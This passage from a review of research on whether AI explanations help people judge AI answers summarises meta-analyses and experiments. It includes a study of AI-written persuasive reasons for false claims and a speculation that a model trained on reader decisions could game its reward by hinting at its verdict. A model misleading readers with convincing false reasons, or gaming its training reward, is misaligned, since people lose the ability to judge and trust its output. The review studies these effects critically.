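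### Weaker studies and larger gains

Haag used a standard checklist for randomised trials to rate each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted its result. The most common problem was that researchers did not explain how they assigned people to groups, or did not check that the groups were alike at the start. Some dropped participants after assigning them, and a few used settings in which participants could have influenced one another.

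Haag judged 17 studies to be at low risk of bias, 12 to raise some concerns and four to be at high risk. The gain from adding explanations to the AI's answers was 0.05 in the low-risk studies (not significantly different from zero), 0.11 in the studies with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk studies. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowered the overall estimate to 0.07, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.15.

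The low-risk label is fairly lenient. Preregistration is uncommon in this field, so Haag did not mark a study down merely for lacking it. Choices that researchers made after seeing their data may therefore have inflated the results of some low-risk studies. However, a statistical test found no sign that researchers had selectively published favourable results. With or without the high-risk studies, the average gain is small and could be close to zero.

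Explanation type made no significant difference (p = .49). The estimates were 0.11 for highlighted features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the estimate for highlighted features was significantly above zero, but the intervals for the other two are wide (−0.26 to 0.21 for counterfactuals) and overlap with it, so this does not show that highlights are the best type. Moderate differences between types could easily have gone undetected.

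Sorting by type also groups very different explanations. A highlighted word in a film review and a highlighted row in a loan application are both feature explanations, but a reader may be able to check only one of them. Haag argues that performance probably depends on how well an explanation fits the task, but few of the studies tested this.

### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

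If explanations help people accept an AI's right answers and overrule its wrong ones, a person and an AI together should do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested how often this happens, using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

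Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. At classifying pictures of birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

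Neither giving an explanation nor stating the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to put less effort into studying both. But their test of explanations is weak because it compared results across the whole literature, where the tasks, AI systems and participants also differed. Those differences could hide an effect as small as the one Haag found. Haag compared groups within the same experiment, which better isolates what an explanation adds.

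In October 2026, the same researchers published a new meta-analysis covering only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find the experiments and extract the data, giving 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same. People working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison.

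Vaccaro and colleagues found that gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = .002). They treat this as exploratory because they tested many overlapping features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Gains were also larger when the AI was better at the task than people were. Bansal and colleagues objected that in this situation, extra agreement alone raises accuracy. The association therefore does not show that explanations made people better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

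### Explanations combined with feedback

Participants in most of these experiments never learned whether their answers were right, so they could only judge each explanation by how convincing it seemed. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the 2024 results too pessimistic. People who learn the correct answer after seeing each explanation can gradually find out which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

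Berger and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and first released their results in 2025. Only ten of these studies gave participants feedback on outcomes. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

The researchers then looked at conditions with explanations. When participants also got feedback, the person and AI together did better than the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.30, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31, a clearly negative result (−0.48 to −0.11). The difference between the two estimates was 0.60, with an interval from zero to 0.94. In conditions without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered.

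None of these studies assigned some participants to get feedback and others to get none. The studies that gave feedback also differed from the others in their tasks, AI systems and participants, and any of these could account for the difference in results. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the features recorded in the 2024 meta-analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. They could not adjust for unrecorded features, and they describe their findings as correlational.

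The positive estimate also rests on very few studies. It uses 24 effect sizes, and the 2025 version, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues), lists only four feedback studies that tested explanations. One of the four used the beer reviews, Amazon reviews and LSAT questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People and the AI were about equally accurate on these items, which makes it easier for the two together to do better than either alone. On the beer reviews, participants who saw explanations did better than the AI, but so did participants who saw only its answers and confidence, who also got feedback.

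Berger and colleagues mainly compare explanations with feedback to explanations without it. Their results show that feedback may be valuable when people see explanations. This leaves a further gap in the evidence, because the comparison doesn't test whether explanations help people who already get feedback. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to receive explanations only, feedback only, both or neither.

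### What pooled accuracy hides

Haag pooled accuracy, as did Schemmer and colleagues, and the other meta-analyses pooled measures of performance more generally. None estimated how explanations change how often people agree with the AI. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing insulin doses in which participants followed the AI's advice significantly more often when it came with explanations. Their accuracy was 65% without explanations and 70% or 73% with them, depending on the type of explanation, but with only about 15 people in each group, this difference was not significant. A meta-analysis of accuracy would include only the second result, although the change in agreement was clearer.

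Opposite effects can also cancel out, as they did on the beer reviews. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time in a two-answer task, and explanations make people accept 3 percentage points more of its right answers and 9 points more of its wrong ones. Agreement rises by 4.5 points and overreliance by 9, but accuracy does not change. The meta-analysis would record an effect of zero for this study, as it would for one in which everybody ignored the explanations.

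The same changes in behaviour can raise accuracy with a better AI and lower it with a worse one, so some of the variation between pooled studies may come from differences in how accurate their AI systems were. Haag could not test this because too few studies reported the necessary figures or the figures varied too little.

Explanations can also change the kinds of errors people make. In an experiment on toxic online comments that Schemmer and colleagues summarise, highlighting suspicious passages led participants to miss more toxic comments but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Accuracy stayed between about 52% and 53% with or without the highlights. The original researchers suggested that participants focused on the highlighted text and paid less attention to the rest. The change in errors matters for moderators because leaving up a threat and deleting a harmless joke have different consequences.

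Most of the explanations in Haag's meta-analysis were also of a kind that chatbot users rarely see. The search terms named technical methods for explaining classifiers, and most of the results concerned highlighted or ranked features. Haag used only the machine-generated explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the written arguments for the logic questions. *AutoAnalysis* covers language models, but it compares results with and without explanations across different experiments. None of these meta-analyses pools experiments that show people the same language-model answer with and without written reasons.

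## Experiments that vary the explanation's quality or how easily it can be checked

The experiments so far mostly compare showing an explanation with showing none, so they average over good explanations and bad ones. Other researchers have changed the explanations by putting faults into them, adding arguments against the answer, or making them easier to check. This gives a better idea of when an explanation informs people and when it only persuades them.

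An explanation can help someone judge an answer only if explanations of right answers differ from explanations of wrong ones in a way the person can notice. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and a reader spots a fault in 60% of its explanations for wrong answers and 10% of its explanations for right ones. The chance that an answer is right then drops to 28% if the reader spots a fault and rises to 84% if not. If the reader spotted faults equally often in both kinds of explanation, the chance would stay at 70% either way, and a reader who rejected every answer with a faulty explanation would mostly be rejecting right answers.

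### Reasons for true and false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) gave people arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. One group saw only the label, while another also saw a reason for it.

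OpenAI's GPT-3 had written the reasons by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because", whatever the facts were. The researchers call the reasons for wrong labels deceptive, though GPT-3 was only finishing a sentence they had begun. Adding up the coefficients in their regression model gives the average rating after participants had seen the AI's feedback:

| Headline | AI's label | Rating with label only | Rating with label and reason |
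|---|---|---|---|
| True | Right | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| False | Right | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| True | Wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 |

In every row, adding a reason moved ratings further towards the AI's label, by about 0.25 points when the label was wrong and 0.07 to 0.15 when it was right. People who saw wrong labels without reasons still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones, but when the wrong labels came with reasons, people rated the false headlines higher.

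The paper's text reports a larger extra effect on true headlines, of 0.72 points, but that figure is an interaction term. Adding the other relevant terms in the model gives the total change in belief, which is the 0.25 points in the table.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more after reading them. The difference could instead come from participants' first ratings. If those leaned toward the correct answer, wrong feedback would have produced bigger changes even with equally good arguments, because someone who already thinks a headline is false cannot change their rating much when an honest system agrees. Comparing labels with and without reasons is more informative, and it shows a smaller effect.

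In a parallel experiment, 610 people judged trivia statements instead of headlines, and there reasons did not significantly change the influence of wrong labels. Even without reasons, calling a false trivia statement true already raised belief in it by 1.19 points, compared with 0.71 points for false headlines. People may have had few opinions about the trivia and deferred to the label.

Danry and colleagues also sorted the reasons by their logic. A reason is valid if the label would have to be right whenever the reason is true. For example, "Each city has hosted the Games twice" is a valid reason for the false claim that Paris has not hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, because it would prove the claim if it were true. "Tokyo is the larger city" is true but does not prove the claim, so it is invalid. A reader needs to know some Olympic history to reject the first argument but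 not the second.

When the AI labelled a false headline true, invalid reasons were less convincing than valid ones (p = .02). The reported coefficient is −0.35, but the difference is about 0.23 points once the statistical model's other terms are included. The average rating with invalid reasons was therefore 2.35, almost the same as with the wrong label alone, so the invalid reasons seem to have added nothing. When the AI labelled a true headline false, invalid reasons worked as well as valid ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need a logical argument to believe something false but not to doubt something true. The experiment used only 28 headlines, so a few unusual ones could also have contributed to the result.

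Participants' scores on a short test of careful reasoning, made up of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, had no significant relation to how much the wrong labels swayed them, whether or not the labels came with reasons. People who said they knew more about a false headline's topic were more inclined to believe the headline when the AI argued for it (p = .02). This is weak evidence that expertise makes people easier to mislead, because it was one of several exploratory tests and participants rated their own knowledge.

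### Faults that readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which kinds of fault people notice in step-by-step reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and reasoning for that verdict. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the original reasoning. The researchers checked that it was sound, then edited some of it to leave out a necessary step, add a contradiction or invent a detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, and then how far they agreed with the verdict.

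| Reasoning | Participants who said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail, but they can notice a missing step only by working out what the argument needs. Since 15.5% of participants reported errors in sound reasoning, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing too. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

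Missing steps also seem to be the most common fault in practice. Park and colleagues collected reasoning chains from six models on 200 scenarios and had GPT-5.2 classify the errors. Steps were missing from roughly 56% to 68% of the chains, depending on the model. The six models also had the most trouble detecting missing steps when given the same error-finding task as the human participants.

Participants who reported an error in faulty reasoning rated their agreement with the verdict at 3.30 on average. Those who missed the error rated it at 4.08, close to the 4.21 for sound reasoning. This fits the idea that a fault affects people's answers only if they notice it. But people who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for an error, or been more willing to report one. Park and colleagues also asked about errors before asking about agreement, which prompted everyone to look for them.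 Chatbot users get no such prompt, so they probably notice fewer errors.

The researchers also made the reasoning sound more confident by adding words such as "definitely" and "obvious". This lowered the share of participants who reported an error in it from 47.0% to 40.5%, but barely changed how often they agreed with the verdict.

Park and colleagues had no answer-only condition, so we can't tell from their results whether faulty reasoning is better or worse than none. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) included one in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*. Their participants watched cooking videos and answered questions such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. An AI system also answered each of the 20 questions and got 16 right. Its explanations marked the relevant stretches of the video and listed the actions, objects and places the system had detected there. One group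 instead saw explanations that belonged to other questions. Each group had about 40 people, and everyone learned the correct answer after each question.

Compared with the AI's answers alone, accurate explanations raised agreement and reduced errors. Mismatched explanations lowered agreement and increased errors. Nourani and colleagues did not report agreement separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, but the formulas for agreement and accuracy given earlier show what must have happened to *R*, the rate at which people accept right answers. Adding the two formulas removes *W*, the rate at which they accept wrong ones:

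agreement + accuracy = 2*pR* + (1 − *p*)

The AI's accuracy, *p*, was 80% in every group. Since agreement and accuracy both fell with mismatched explanations, *R* must have fallen too. These explanations made people reject right answers that they would have accepted with no explanation. By the same reasoning, accurate explanations made them accept more right answers.

Participants with mismatched explanations also answered faster than those who saw only the AI's answers. Nourani and colleagues suggest that these participants lost trust in the system and quickly dismissed it. The markers may also have misled them directly, because someone who jumps to the wrong part of a video will not see the orange and may conclude that nobody cut it.

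Either way, a strange explanation was a poor reason to doubt the answer, because the researchers had attached mismatched explanations to right and wrong answers alike. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, every self-contradictory explanation came with a wrong answer, so readers who noticed a contradiction were right to be suspicious. How much it helps to spot faults in a real system's explanations depends on how often those faults accompany wrong answers. For reasoning traces, Palod and colleagues cite research that found only a loose connection between whether the trace is correct and whether the answer is.

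### Arguments for and against an answer

A system could argue against its own answer rather than leave readers to find any faults themselves. Palod and colleagues tested this alongside the raw traces and one-sided arguments described earlier. Their 125 participants, 25 in each of five groups, had finished secondary school but were not experts, and the researchers chose exam problems that most of them would not be able to solve. Each person judged eight of the AI's answers, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

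Some participants saw only the answer. The others also saw the raw trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it.

The paper reports accuracy and recall, which here means the share of right answers that people accepted (*R*). Because half of the AI's answers were right, these two figures also determine how often people accepted wrong ones:

*W* = 1 + *R* − 2 × accuracy

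For the raw traces, for example, *W* is 1 + 0.760 − 1.208 = 0.552, or 55.2%. The third column of this table is calculated the same way, and the fourth is the difference between the second and third.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 | 60.4% |
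| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

Compared with the answer alone, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 2. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 5. Two-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 6, so people accepted the same share of answers overall as with the answer alone (57.3%) but judged them more accurately.

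Traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones exactly as much as two-sided arguments did, and accuracy was the same with both. These results do not support the paper's abstract, which describes traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative" and says that only two-sided arguments genuinely helped people make this distinction. In another table in the paper, where acceptance rates differ slightly, traces did not raise acceptance of wrong answers (54.0%, against 54.2% for the answer alone).

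People accepted wrong answers about eight points less often with two-sided arguments than with traces, but they also accepted right answers about eight points less often. Two-sided arguments could therefore be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with the dose of a dangerous drug.

All these differences are uncertain because each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 14 points either way, and wider if one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. The six-point drop in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance, and the 15-point rise in right answers accepted barely exceeds that margin. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests.

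The two-sided arguments may also have worked more like a warning than like evidence. One problem asked for the value of an integral, and the AI's answer was right. The case against it listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting the wrong sign in one step, without showing that the AI had made any of them. Someone could write a list like that for almost any answer. It would remind readers that the answer might be wrong, but a one-sentence warning would do the same, and the experiment had no group that saw only a warning.

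Participants said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the raw traces helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

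The reported rates imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. A trace that was hard to follow was therefore a weak sign of a wrong answer. People who couldn't check the mathematics still gained something from the traces, perhaps because they could notice when the text was muddled.

### The cost of checking

Even when an explanation would let people catch a mistake, they may not bother to use it. As described earlier, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. A simplified version of their account fits in one line. Let *b* be the value of a correct answer, *p* the chance that the AI is right, *q* the chance of being right after checking, and *c* the cost of the effort. Checking is worthwhile if:

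*b*(*q* − *p*) > *c*

Suppose a correct answer earns ten cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking always reveals the truth. Checking then adds at most two cents to a person's expected earnings. If the AI is right 98% of the time, checking adds at most 0.2 cents. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations, as in much earlier research. In harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance. They also reduced it more when they were easier to understand. Offering more money for correct answers reduced overreliance too, as the inequality predicts, because a larger *b* makes checking more worthwhile. The last experiment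 measured how much money explanations were worth to participants, who valued them more when they were easier to understand and when the task was harder.

Mazes suit this theory well because finding a route can take a long search, but anyone can easily check whether a proposed route runs into a wall. The marked stretches of video in the experiment by Nourani and colleagues were also easy to check, since watching a few seconds takes less effort than searching a whole recording.

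By contrast, a written reason for believing a headline takes seconds to read, but the reader may need to search elsewhere to find out whether it is true. Making the reason shorter or clearer makes it easier to read but not much easier to check. The maze results therefore show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but not that ordinary chatbot explanations do.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared two kinds of task that may differ in this respect. Two of their three experiments used visual puzzles in which the solver picks the missing panel that completes the pattern in a grid of shapes. The third used LSAT questions. All the participants were university students in science and technology subjects. They earned ten shekels (roughly three dollars) per correct answer, far more than most experiments of this kind pay.

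In the first puzzle experiment, 27 students gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each stage. The explanation was either a few lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the parts of the image that had most influenced a specialised model. The explanations made students more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation (p = .010).

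That extra confidence could make people harder to correct. When the AI disagreed with a student's first answer, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident.

In the second experiment, 100 students, split into five groups of 20, worked on ten puzzles. The group without AI help got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw the AI's answers, either alone or with text, a heat map or a probability for each option. They got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences between them.

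Error recovery (correcting the AI's wrong answers) was lowest with the text explanations, at 16.2%, and highest with the probabilities, at 37.5%. The overall difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .055). Another weakness is that different models supplied the answers in different groups. To keep the AI's accuracy at 60% in every group, Cohen and colleagues selected the puzzles separately for each, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles.

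The LSAT experiment had a very different result. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT (GPT-5), which got six of them right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
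| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with showing the answer alone, a far larger gain than in any experiment described earlier that added written reasons to an answer. Students who saw the explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI, which scored 60%, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

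Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can use a written explanation more easily when the problem is also in words, because on a visual puzzle they have to match each phrase to the shapes it describes. This fits the idea that explanations help most when they are easy to check, but the researchers did not measure how much effort checking took. The two tasks also used different AI models, and the quality of the explanations may have differed.

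Another possible reason the LSAT explanations succeeded is that they covered every answer option. The researchers asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two about each one, including those it had not chosen, so when it chose wrongly, readers could still compare its comments on the wrong and correct options. An argument for the chosen answer alone gives much less help with finding the right one. The short comments may also have made the questions easier to read for students at an Israeli university, since the researchers required good English but did not test it.

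The expert explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, and they did not significantly improve accuracy in that experiment or in this one. This makes it more likely that the gain with ChatGPT depended on what the explanation contained, not just on having one to read.

The LSAT result needs repeating with more people. With 20 students and four wrong AI answers each, the error-recovery rates correspond to 38 corrections out of 80 with ChatGPT's explanations and 22 out of 80 with the answer alone. The paper also reports the same test statistic (*H* = 22.30) for the differences in error recovery and in accuracy. Two different outcomes would rarely produce identical values, so one of them is probably a copying error. The evidence that error recovery improved is less secure than the evidence for accuracy, which is also supported by separate comparisons between the groups (all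 p < .001).

### Explanations trained on human decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues trained a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions (*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, October 2026), whereas developers usually train models to give correct answers or to write text that people like. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text. They saw a list of things to look for in the text, such as a particular turn of phrase or a pattern in its structure, but they did not see an AI's answer.

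The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read texts with cues from three leading models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI ones. One reason may be that the models tended to list signs of human authorship whether a human or an AI had written the text, which would not help readers tell the two apart.

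Shu and colleagues then used these decisions to train a simulator, a set of small neural networks that predicts what a person will decide after reading a text and its cues. In 64.1% of pairs of explanations of the same text, the simulator picked the one that had led more people to the right decision. Finally, they trained the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 by reinforcement learning, giving its outputs a higher reward when the simulator predicted that a reader would decide correctly.

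In a new randomized experiment, people who saw the resulting explanations were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, compared with about 51% to 55% for those who saw other explanations. Some of the other explanations came from models trained for their own accuracy or for human approval. Others came from the method being tested, but with training on decisions made by a language model playing a human reader, so the data from real people seem to have been important. The method also worked on a second task, guessing a politician's party from a speech, where accuracy was 61.7%, over ten points higher than with explanations from a model that had only received a prompt.

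These gains are large for explanations that never state an answer, but people may not have judged the texts better for themselves. The reward depends only on whether the reader decides correctly. Language models are good at recognising AI-written text, so Qwen could have learned to hint at its verdict by listing signs of AI writing whenever it judged a text to be AI-written. Readers who followed the hints would usually be right without weighing any evidence. Researchers could test this with texts that the model misjudges. Readers who only follow hints will repeat the model's mistakes on those texts, but if the cues help people examine the writing, some should still decide correctly.

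## Measures of how carefully people think when shown an explanation

Since the agreement rate cannot show how carefully people thought, researchers have turned to seven other measures. Each can mislead.

| Measure | Why it might indicate careful thought | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Checking takes time | Reading a longer text, confusion or distraction |
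| Gaze | People look at the evidence they use | Looking without thinking |
| Opening sources | Doubtful readers look things up | Idle clicking (and people who check from memory leave no clicks) |
| Following an instruction hidden in the explanation | Only people who read the text can follow it | Reading every word without evaluating any of it |
| Rejecting a tempting wrong answer | The person has to override a first impression | Knowing the puzzle already, or distrusting the AI |
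| Saying "I don't know" | The person has noticed a gap in their knowledge | Not bothering to answer |
| Confidence that tracks accuracy | The person has judged their own work well | A general loss of confidence among overconfident people |

Response time and source clicks are the easiest measures to record. In the experiments described earlier, people responded most slowly after GPT-4o's propaganda, while Theta's explanations made no significant difference to either measure. Both are imperfect signs of careful thinking, because someone who remembers the 1900 Paris Games can catch a mistake in two seconds without opening a source, while someone else can puzzle over a paragraph for a minute and learn nothing.

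### Reading times and a hidden instruction

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to study trust and assumed that participants would read the explanations. When the data suggested otherwise, they made that the subject of their paper, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*

Researchers analysed the decisions of 283 people, who each looked at the records of 15 Portuguese university students and predicted who would graduate and who would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group saw only the AI's suggestions. The other three also saw which facts had counted most towards each suggestion, shown as coloured highlights in the student's record, a bar chart or a written description.

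In the later part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation. It told readers to choose the option that contradicted both the student's record and the AI's suggestion. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test in the questionnaire, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction.

Spillner and colleagues first thought this meant hardly anyone had taken the task seriously, but the answers suggested otherwise. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after people saw the AI's suggestions. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took over 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on the difficult cases.

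The hidden instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested. The test therefore mainly shows that people don't read the reasons for a conclusion they already hold. It may exaggerate how often they skip those reasons, since some participants could have seen the instruction and ignored it because it told them to give a plainly wrong answer.

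The response times fit this interpretation. People made their final choice about twice as fast when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Reading speed cannot explain the difference, because the explanations had the same format in both cases. But the group without explanations showed the same pattern, so people must have spent at least some of the extra time on the disagreement itself.

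People almost never changed an answer that the AI agreed with (0.68% of cases). The explanations therefore can't have done much to expose mistakes that a person and the AI shared, which nobody else is likely to catch.

Compared with the group that saw no explanation, people took about 1.9 times as long when the explanation used highlights, 3.2 times as long when it used bar charts and 4.0 times as long when it used text. All three formats contained the same kind of information, and Spillner and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the time needed to read a paragraph or navigate a chart.

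The two slower formats, text and bar charts, were also the more persuasive. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time overall. The odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with bar charts as with no explanation. With text, they were 6.5 times as high for people without previous experience of AI, but the statistical model implies they were only about 1.8 times as high for people with some experience.

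If people had used the extra time to examine the reasons, they should have switched mainly when the AI was right. Some did, but others did not:

| Group | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanation, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| All formats, no AI experience | 51.0% | 40.2% |
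| All formats, AI experience | 47.1% | 32.3% |

Readers without AI experience followed the written explanations almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experience made no significant difference to how long people took. Two groups can therefore spend similar time on the same text but differ greatly in how well they tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences in this table for significance, and they planned the whole analysis only after seeing the data. The formats are also hard to compare. The text and bar-chart groups took part in a second round, in which a real model replaced the simulated AI, so the AI may have made different mistakes. Comparing people with and without experience who read the same text avoids this problem, but experienced people may differ in other ways, such as education.

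### Where nurses looked

Eye tracking can at least separate time spent on an explanation from time spent on the evidence. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, recorded the gaze of 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses). An AI system suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. Everyone did this once with explanations and once without, in varying order. The explanations were a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

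When shown explanations, participants spent more of their looking time on the part of the screen containing the advice (a median of 23.7%, versus 18.8% without explanations) and less on the shift plan (63.5% versus 71.2%). Both differences were statistically significant. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident either way.

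Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that participants relied on the explanations instead of checking for themselves. They believe participants treated an explanation as reassurance and looked less at the plan the decision depended on.

On average, time on the advice rose from 28 to 42 seconds and time on the plan fell from 124 to 104, while the total for the three areas that the researchers tracked stayed at about 162 seconds. These averages give some support to the idea that participants shifted attention from the plan to the advice instead of spending more time overall. However, individuals varied widely, and only the changes in shares of time were reliable. Shares are weak evidence of such a shift, because adding text to one part of a screen gives people more to read there, which lowers the share for everything else even if they study the plan just as closely.

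Time spent looking at the plan also includes time spent finding what to check. Without an explanation, a manager has to search the plan to find out why the AI proposed moving a nurse. If the explanation mentions overstaffing, the manager can go straight to the number of staff on that shift. That would shorten the search without making the check any worse.

The unchanged acceptance rate doesn't show whether people stopped checking the suggestions either. If they had, they should have accepted more bad ones, but the researchers did not report separate acceptance rates for good and bad suggestions. With 16 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change. Three participants never noticed the explanations, so the explanations cannot have reassured them.

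The gaze data are therefore consistent with people either checking less or searching more efficiently. Researchers could distinguish the two by including suggestions with a fault that is visible only in the plan, such as a day off for the only qualified nurse on a shift. If explanations replace checking, people should miss more of these faults when they see explanations.

Several participants said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but acceptance of the advice hardly changed. People's reports of how an explanation influenced them are a poor substitute for recording their behavior.

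### Confidence and knowing one's limits

Deliberation includes judging one's own work, such as noticing that an answer was partly a guess. Researchers can study this by comparing people's confidence with their accuracy. Calibration, defined earlier, measures only part of this ability. Someone who feels 70% sure of every answer and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help them choose which answers to check. It would help only if they felt surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, a property called resolution.

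In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper in *Information Systems Research*, researchers tested whether explanations improve either of these. They asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four flats. For each flat, agents could make the prediction themselves or hand it over to an AI without first seeing the AI's figure. Beforehand, half of the agents saw charts of how the AI's predictions generally depended on features such as living space and year of construction. Everyone saw three examples of the AI's predictions, and the group that saw the charts also got explanations of these examples.

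Agents who saw the explanations expected to get 43.7% of prices right to within 10%, but got 14.4% right. The other agents expected to get 54.2% right and got 10.8%. The difference in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance. Overconfidence, the gap between expected and actual accuracy, was 29.3 percentage points with explanations and 43.3 without, mostly because agents who saw explanations had lower expectations.

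The agents with explanations also handed more flats over to the AI (54%, compared with 41%). The average error in the resulting prices fell from about €335,000 to €184,000, though the AI alone would have been off by only about €114,000.

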